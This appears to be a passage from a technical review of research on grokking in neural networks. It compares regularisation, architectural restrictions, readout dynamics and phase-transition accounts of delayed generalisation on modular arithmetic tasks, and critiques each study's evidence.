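Kazanskii's method, geometric dimensionality regularisation (GeomDR), changes the shape of the representation without using any information about the task. It finds the principal axes of each hidden layer's representation and penalises variance outside the leading d* axes. In the standard set-up, the network trains without the penalty for the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps to generalise, using the best GeomDR settings for each case.

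| Task | MLP | MLP with GeomDR | Transformer | Transformer with GeomDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 97 | 362,100 | 6,900 | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Division mod 97 | 330,900 | 8,400 | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 72,600 | 48,900 |

The 52-fold speed-up for addition in the MLP depends on a weak baseline. When Kazanskii raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1, the MLP needed only 27,200 steps without GeomDR, which reduces the speed-up to about fourfold. GeomDR's results also depend on tuning. With a weaker penalty than the best one, the MLPs on permutations averaged at least 176,000 steps whatever the value of d*, and some never generalised.

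Low dimension isn't enough for generalisation either, since effective dimension in the ordinary MLPs first halved long before they generalised. Compression can even hinder generalisation in wider transformers. With GeomDR and d* still at 4, only two of five runs generalised at twice the standard width, and one of five at four times the standard width, whereas all did without GeomDR.

GeomDR may also work partly by changing the size of the representation. The penalty is a sum of variances rather than a share of the total, so a network can lower it by shrinking the whole representation. Kazanskii reports no control that shrinks the representation without changing its shape.

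*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) instead disturbs the representation, by replacing each example's representation at every step with a blend of 90% of itself and 10% of another example's. This delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average over ten runs (p = 0.044). The paper holds the weight norm constant and concludes that the concentration of the representation drives grokking. But W also trains on these blends, each labelled with the answer for only one of its two examples, so the delay could equally come from the readout.

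### Removing freedom from the architecture

Architectural changes have produced some of the largest effects. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) restricted a one-layer transformer before training. The layers of a transformer add their outputs to a running vector, and Yildirim rescaled this vector to length 1 before each layer and after each addition, so the network could store information only in the vector's direction. Yildirim also rescaled each class's row of W to length 1 and capped the class scores at 10. The table shows the average number of epochs, over ten runs, needed to generalise for this "bounded sphere" trained without weight decay and for a transformer with standard layer normalisation.

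| Task | Layer normalisation | Bounded sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 113, learning rate 0.0001 | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Addition mod 113, learning rate 0.0006 | 7,800 | 820 |
| Multiplication mod 113 | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| Permutations | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | Never (0 of 10 runs) |

On addition and multiplication, training and test accuracy rose together, so the delay disappeared. These runs used no weight decay, so it can't have been clearing away memorised answers. The multiplication result is the most useful for separating the encoder from the readout, because Yildirim rescaled W in the standard networks for that task too. The thirteenfold difference therefore comes from the restriction on the running vector.

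The permutation runs served as a negative control. The bounded networks fitted all their training pairs but stayed near chance on the test pairs. Yildirim concludes that the sphere suits the circular structure of modular arithmetic and isn't a general aid to training. That is plausible, although the comparison depends on runs at a learning rate of 0.001. At the lower rates used for addition, even the standard networks failed to learn permutations within 100,000 epochs.

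In a separate experiment, Yildirim replaced learned attention with a fixed average over the three input symbols. Networks with layer normalisation then learned addition without a delay in all ten runs. Yildirim argues that learned attention lets a network memorise specific ordered pairs, and that averaging forces it to treat (a, b) and (b, a) alike.

The second part can't be strictly true, because the same averaging networks reached 99% test accuracy on permutations, where order usually matters. A network that ignored order could get at most about two-thirds of those test pairs right, so these networks must retain some information about it. Averaging may still push the network towards treating the two orders alike. If it treated them identically, training on 30% of the addition table would cover 51% of it, because each pair also gives the answer for the reversed pair. Power and colleagues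 found that more data can remove the delay by itself, so part of the effect may have little to do with attention and memorisation.

The same reasoning applies to one of Howe's most reliable results. When the only partners were mirrored pairs, (a, b) and (b, a), all 15 runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times.

### A readout that becomes organised first

In Chou and colleagues' account, the early readout is biased, and the bias fades as the encoder improves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes almost the opposite role for the readout in modular addition, with W reaching a good arrangement first and then guiding the embeddings into it.

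W can move first because it receives a dense gradient. For one example, this gradient is (π − y)φ(x)ᵀ, where π lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. No probability is exactly zero, so every example changes every row of W. But the embedding of a number receives a gradient only from pairs that contain it. When the model trains on 30% of the table for addition mod 97, each number appears in about 58 of the 2,822 training pairs. This difference should matter less with Adam-type optimisers, which rescale small gradients. Tan and colleagues also take the order of events mainly from earlier studies.

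Their own contribution concerns what an organised W does to the embeddings:

1. The gradient that reaches the representation is Wᵀ(π − y), a weighted sum of the rows of W.
2. If W has effective rank 2, its rows lie almost entirely in one plane, so this gradient does too, whatever the example.
3. Suppose the representation is roughly A(e_a + e_b), where e_a and e_b are the embeddings and A is a fixed matrix. The gradient for each embedding is then AᵀWᵀ(π − y), which also stays in a plane.
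4. Weight decay shrinks any part of an embedding outside that plane, because no gradient maintains it.

Within the plane, and under further assumptions, they prove that the best arrangement of the embeddings is a circle of evenly spaced points.

They also explain why W would settle in a plane. The usual theory of neural collapse predicts that 97 classes will spread over 96 dimensions. They estimate that this lowers the loss by only about 0.24 compared with a circle. But it raises the sum of W's singular values, a proxy for the weight decay penalty, from 13.9 to 96.5. The circle therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty once the weight decay coefficient exceeds about 0.003.

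If this account is right, a good readout W should speed up the encoder's learning. In Jia's transfer experiment, copying a trained readout into a new network shortened the delay at least tenfold, which fits that prediction.

But the theory doesn't prove that W becomes organised first. It assumes that W already has rank 2 and that the representation is already aligned with it, as they are at the end of training. W and the representation also influence each other. The gradient for W is built from φ(x), and Tan and colleagues show that, once training settles, each row of W is a combination of the classes' mean representations. So W can hardly become organised while the representation is still useless. They also compare W only with the embeddings. The hidden layer between the two is part of the encoder as well, and it could improve before either.

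Rank 2 is also a special case. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five frequencies, which take up ten dimensions. A W of rank 10 would still restrict the embeddings, but much less than a W of rank 2.

### Changing only the readout

Changing the encoder can move the jump by thousands of steps or prevent it. But W kept training in all the encoder experiments, so they don't rule out that W also plays a part. Three other experiments come closer to changing W alone.

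Yildirim added the rescaled W to a standard transformer with layer normalisation, and the long delay remained. So the lengths of W's rows don't explain the delay in that network. But rescaling doesn't constrain the directions of the rows, and those would be wrong in a readout biased towards the training examples.

Howe limited the size of W in a transformer with layer normalisation before each block. All five runs generalised without the true-structure term, but only two of five did with it. Limiting the norm of all the weights made the failed runs generalise, and so did limiting the norm of W alone. An oversized readout can therefore stop a network from generalising, but in these runs the true-structure term caused the problem.

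Janati and colleagues froze W completely, but only after grokking. In one run, the control lost accuracy within 710 steps, while a copy with W frozen stayed at 100% for all 2,000 steps of the test. Freezing the number embeddings instead only postponed the collapse. These freezing experiments, like their swaps of W across a single update, concern the loss of generalisation rather than the delay before generalisation.

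None of these studies reports the most direct test, which would be to train a classifier on modular addition with W frozen at its starting values and see whether the delay shrinks.

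## Tests for a true phase transition

Most of the experiments described so far follow a network through training. Physicists who study grokking usually compare trained networks instead, and ask whether a small change in the amount of data, noise or weight decay leads to a sharply different final state. Some conclude that grokking is a phase transition, though final states can differ sharply without any sudden change during training.

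### What physicists require

A phase transition needs an order parameter, a quantity that tells two phases apart, such as magnetisation in iron. The experimenter varies a control parameter, such as temperature, and watches how the order parameter responds. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) explains that in a continuous transition the order parameter does not jump, but its susceptibility (how strongly it responds to a small push) can change abruptly at the critical point. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps. In both cases, the change must get sharper as the system grows.

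At a first-order transition point, both phases can exist, so repeated measurements fall into two groups. First-order transitions also show hysteresis, meaning that the switching point depends on the direction of approach. For example, water can stay liquid when cooled below freezing.

Two groups in a small system are only weak evidence of a true phase transition. *Detecting Multiple Phase Transitions in Lattice Systems with Intrinsic Dimensions* (2026) treats them as suggestive and considers whether they stay apart or merge as the system grows. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) has stronger evidence for its model. The susceptibility peak grew roughly in proportion to system size, and the jump extrapolated to a non-zero value for an infinite system.

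Work on grokking often falls short of this. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* models the time left before generalisation as a power law in the gap between the representation's entropy and a threshold. The fit explains 54% of the variance, and the paper links it to the slowing-down that physicists see near critical points. But the fitted exponent of 1.65 implies that entropy falls faster as it nears the threshold.

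### Competing minima in a two-layer network

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, worked out a first-order theory. In their main example, the inputs are lists of d random numbers, and the target is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with z = w\* · x and ε = −0.3,

where w\* is a fixed "teacher" direction of length 1. The network has N hidden units, and both layers train. The order parameter is Φ = w · w\*, the overlap between one hidden unit's weight vector w and the teacher direction.

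Training combines gradient descent, weight decay and random noise, and continues until the statistics of the weights settle. The theory then gives the probability of each overlap as

P(Φ) ∝ exp(−d S(Φ)),

where S has one or more minima. Because d multiplies S, small differences between minima matter more in larger systems. If one minimum is 0.1 higher than another, a unit is roughly 22% as likely to be there when d = 15, but only 0.00003% as likely when d = 150.

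As the data increase or the noise falls, the network passes through three phases:

1. At first, the only lowest minimum is at Φ = 0. Units have no preferred overlap with the teacher, although their weights gradually come to vary more along its direction.
2. At a critical point, minima near Φ = ±1 become equally low, and some units move there. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to droplets of water forming in vapour. The units that move reduce the network's error, and the error is what makes the new minima attractive. This feedback keeps the minima level over a range of conditions, so the share of aligned units grows bit by bit.
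3. Eventually the new minima are the lowest, and almost all units align.

The transition occurs when n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN) reaches about 30.2, where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise and σₐ² a scale for the readout weights. For the paper's starting settings (n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σₐ² = 8/N), this gives σ² = 0.18. In ensembles of 200 trained networks, the cubic part of the target began to appear at about that noise level, and it appeared more sharply as Rubin and colleagues scaled the networks up, which is the right kind of evidence for a phase transition.

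It is less clear that the transition is grokking. The theory describes only networks that have finished training, so it does not describe the delay before generalisation. It also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all inputs, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance. They report that the feature learning still occurs in finite data sets, where a gap does appear. In their second example, modular addition, the training set contains every pair, so there are no unseen pairs to test on.

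Even in this theory, only individual hidden units change abruptly. For modular addition with p = 401, the network's error falls by 30% across the mixed phase, which runs from σ² = 0.227 to 0.175. A measure that averages over the whole representation, such as critical dimension, could therefore change gradually even from one fully trained network to the next. The theory also averages over the readout weights, so it can't show whether W is biased.

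### Does the boundary sharpen with the modulus?

Bi and colleagues tested for sharpening in trained transformers. They used the modulus p as the system size, because increasing p enlarges the same task, whereas widening the network changes the model. They kept the rest of the network fixed, with two layers and a width of 128. The control parameter was f, the fraction of the table used for training.

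Their order parameter comes from the representations of held-out pairs. They measured the variance along each principal axis and calculated the head–tail contrast,

HTC = log(variance along the five largest axes / variance along all the others).

HTC is high when a few directions dominate. Bi and colleagues averaged it over the last 40 logged checkpoints of each run, so the average describes the end of training.

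The main sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 starting points for each combination, or 6,500 runs. A second sweep of 3,300 runs looked more closely at the boundary, with primes up to 397. The analysis had three steps:

1. For each p and f, they calculated U = 1 − ⟨HTC⁴⟩/(3⟨HTC²⟩²), where the brackets denote averages over the 50 runs. At a true transition, the curves of U against f for different sizes should cross near a common point.
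2. They measured how much HTC varied between runs. In a smooth crossover, the peak of this variation levels off as p grows. At a transition, it keeps growing as a power of p.
3. To determine the order of the transition, they looked for a negative minimum of U and for runs falling into two groups, both signs of a first-order transition.

| Result for addition | Main sweep | Sweep near the boundary |
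|---|---|---|
| Fraction f at which the curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of power law over levelling off (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Minimum of U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

ΔAIC compares how well two formulas fit, and a value above 10 usually counts as strong support for the better one. Bi and colleagues conclude that the boundary behaves like a transition rather than a smooth crossover. They don't settle its order, because the negative minimum suggests a first-order transition but the runs formed a single group even for the largest primes. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results with somewhat weaker support (ΔAIC of 9.2 and 8.7). Estimates of one critical exponent ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, which is too wide a range to identify which class of transition this might be.

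The case against a crossover is weaker than the ΔAIC values suggest. The rival formula, 1 − e^(−bp), can't grow faster than linearly in p. If the peak grew faster than that for a while and levelled off only beyond p = 397, the power law would still fit better. The second sweep also has only six primes to fit.

A negative U does not require two phases either. If 49 of 50 runs had an HTC of 1 and the other had 5, U would be −1.05.

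A bigger worry is that no run lasted longer than 40,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues found that networks grok more slowly when trained on a smaller fraction of the table, and that those given 10% or 20% did not grok within 40,000 epochs. The boundary might therefore be the fraction below which grokking takes longer than 40,000 steps. The same number of steps also gives fewer passes through the data as p grows. With batches of 512 and f = 0.4, 40,000 steps amount to about 18,000 passes at p = 53 but only 325 at p = 397. Longer runs would show whether the boundary moves.

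*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) applies finite-size analysis to training time, with network width as the system size. A dimension describing how gradient changes spread fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 afterwards, and stayed above 1 in networks that never grokked. This result links grokking to a change in the gradients, but doesn't show how fast the representation changes.

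### Escape from a metastable state

A first-order transition could cause a long delay if the network got stuck in the wrong phase. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, developed this idea in a minimal model, a deep linear network whose L layers multiply together into a single matrix. Each learnable feature contributes separately to the loss:

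½(v − s)² + (Lβ/2)v^(2/L),

where s is the feature's strength in the data, v is how strongly the network has learned it, and β is the strength of weight decay. With three or more layers and moderate β, there are two minima, one at v = 0 and one where the network has learned the feature. A barrier separates them.

Training on small random batches makes the gradient noisy, and the noise can eventually push the network over the barrier. The noise is stronger with a smaller batch size B or a larger learning rate η, and the average escape time τ follows

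ln τ = ln τ₀ + cB/η,

where c depends on the barrier. If τ₀ is 10 steps and escape takes 1,000, doubling the batch size would raise the escape time to 100,000.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a network with 170 parameters and two features. They first trained it with weight decay strong enough to remove one feature, then reduced β to 0.32. The network took about 5,500 epochs to recover the feature, whereas networks with random starting weights learned both in about ten. Across five learning rates, with the batch size fixed at 64, ln τ lay close to a straight line in B/η (R² = 0.991). This supports the formula well, although a delay proportional to 1/η would give an R² of 0.91 on the same five rates.

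There is also a problem with the trap, because under the formula above, the state with both features has the lower loss only when β is below about 0.295. At the stated value of 0.32, the network would have been escaping into a state with higher loss.

The experiment that looks most like grokking used only 25 training examples, and its test error fell sharply after about 1,500 epochs. But the stated batch size was again 64, so unless the batches repeated examples, each contained the whole training set and introduced no sampling noise.

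Three predictions remain untested on the usual grokking tasks:

- The delay grows exponentially with B/η.
- Deeper networks wait longer.
- A task with several features produces up to that many separate jumps.

Existing results count against the first as a general law. Networks trained on the full data set at every step have no batch noise but can still grok, as Kumar and colleagues' regression network did. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) instead models the delay as inversely proportional to the learning rate times weight decay. This formula, calibrated on one setting, predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%.

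Testing an intermediate learning rate could help distinguish the two laws. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which also describes grokking as escape from a metastable state, reports about 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 at 10⁻². An exponential law fitted to these two points predicts about 1,400 steps at 10⁻³, while a power law predicts about 5,500.

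### Slow relaxation without a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, argue that there is no barrier to cross. When a liquid is cooled too quickly, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement, forming a glass, and then move slowly towards a more stable arrangement. In their analogy, the training loss is the energy. Training lowers the loss so quickly that the network ends up in a memorising state, where the gradients are tiny and further progress is slow.

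Zhang and colleagues estimated entropy, the logarithm of the volume of parameter space that has a given training loss and test accuracy. A barrier would show up as a scarcity of networks with low training loss and middling test accuracy. They sampled the parameters of a one-layer transformer with p = 67, using a method that favours combinations of loss and accuracy it has visited less often. On both tasks that produced grokking, they found no such scarcity, and at low training loss generalising networks took up far more volume than memorising ones. The test accuracy of the most common networks also changed continuously with training loss. They concluded that grokking is not a first-order transition.

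This is good evidence that generalising solutions aren't rare, but it doesn't rule out a first-order transition, because even a first-order transition looks continuous at a single size. Test accuracy may also fail to reveal a barrier, since two networks that both score 50% can be far apart in parameter space with no easy route between them. Rubin and colleagues' transition occurs as data or noise varies, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the training set fixed.

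Their method also led to an optimiser that explores more widely. A model trained with it generalised after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while its weight norm rose to about 175. Fixing the norm at 30 also largely removed the delay under ordinary training, so small weights can help but aren't necessary.

A follow-up, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tracked how far the weights moved over intervals of 20 epochs. The distance fell a hundredfold in the first 100 epochs and another hundredfold by the end of training. The paper describes no burst of movement when the network generalised, at around epoch 3,000, although averaging over 20 runs could hide a short one. The longer the network had trained, the less sensitive copies of it were to small disturbances, as in an ageing glass.

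After memorisation, the weights moved along an almost straight path. This is consistent with the network behaving like a glass, but also with a simple downhill drift. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* proves that weak weight decay produces such a drift after the network has fitted its data, without any noise or barrier.

Whenever the path became too straight, Chan and colleagues swapped random pairs of weights within each layer, moving about 2% of the layer's weights. This cut the time to generalise to about 650 epochs. Adding strong random noise also shortened it. Noise would also speed up an escape over a barrier, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts.

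### How far single runs can mislead

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, repeatedly trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters and counted how many runs generalised, defined as reaching 70% accuracy on held-out examples. One task was (a·b + c·d) mod 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs. The network learned the task almost perfectly with 40% of the inputs in the training set, but none of ten runs generalised with about 8%. The failures therefore came from too little training data rather than a limit on what the network could learn.

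The threshold depended mainly on the number of possible answers. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs succeeded mod 8, but only four succeeded mod 10. Weight decay also mattered. On addition mod 10, raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the success rate from 20% to 90%, but raising it to 1 reduced the rate to zero.

Near such thresholds, rounding errors can determine whether a run succeeds. Ootani repeated 300 runs on addition mod 10 with a different number of CPU threads, which changes only the order in which numbers are added. This flipped the result in 49 runs, but the number of successes hardly changed (74 and 81). Moving from a CPU to a GPU flipped 19 of 100 runs, with 86 and 85 successes. Earlier tests with only a few runs had suggested that both changes had large effects.

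Each run's score depends on only about 20 test pairs, because addition mod 10 has 100 pairs and 80% were used for training. An accuracy threshold can also exaggerate a jump, as the linear models showed, though Ootani's main conclusions held at thresholds of 60% and 80%. Training accuracy was never far ahead of test accuracy, so the study is more about whether a network generalises than about how long after fitting the training data it does so.

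The warning about small samples still applies to the wider dispute. Chou and colleagues used three starting points for each network. If 30% of runs behave in a certain way, a sample of three will include none of them about a third of the time.

### Sharp between networks, gradual during training

The gradual curves of Chou and colleagues don't refute Rubin and colleagues' theory or the finite-size results, because a transition can be sharp in the amount of training data and still be gradual over the course of training. Suppose networks trained on less than 40% of a table stay at a critical dimension of 30, while those trained on more end at 5. A network trained on 41% could still improve by the same small amount in each of 10,000 epochs.

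Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, make the same distinction. Their theory ranks regions of parameter space by

n × (average training loss) + k log n,

where n is the number of examples, k is half the region's effective number of parameters, and lower is better. The preferred region can switch sharply at a critical n. But during training n is fixed, and the ranking doesn't determine when or how the optimiser moves from one region to another.

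Gning and Dohmatob solved a linear model in which the time to generalise grows without limit as the sample grows, even though the useful weight follows a smooth S-shaped curve.

Refuting a transition between final states requires comparing those states. At each training fraction, one could start some networks from a memorising solution and others from a generalising one, and train them all until they stop changing. If the outcome depends on the starting point over a range of fractions, and this persists as p grows, the transition is probably first-order. If the outcomes agree and the boundary stops sharpening at large p, there is no transition. Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments cover only the generalising starting point.

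Rubin and colleagues' theory also predicts that individual hidden units near the boundary form two groups, aligned and unaligned, that separate more clearly in larger networks. A single group that shifts gradually would count against the theory.

Noise-driven escape is easier to test with training curves, because a trapped network should make no steady progress on the feature it lacks. An average over many features could still look smooth if the network learned each one at a different time. A better test is to follow one feature, such as a single Fourier frequency, in one run. Steady growth in that feature throughout the delay would be evidence against a trap.

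None of these tests would show whether the representation changes suddenly during training. To test that, one could measure what share of the delay the main fall in critical dimension takes up, and repeat the measurement at larger sizes. Lyu and colleagues' theorem implies that this share shrinks in a different limit, as the initial weights grow ever larger. If the share stayed the same as p grew, the change would be no more abrupt in large systems than in small ones.
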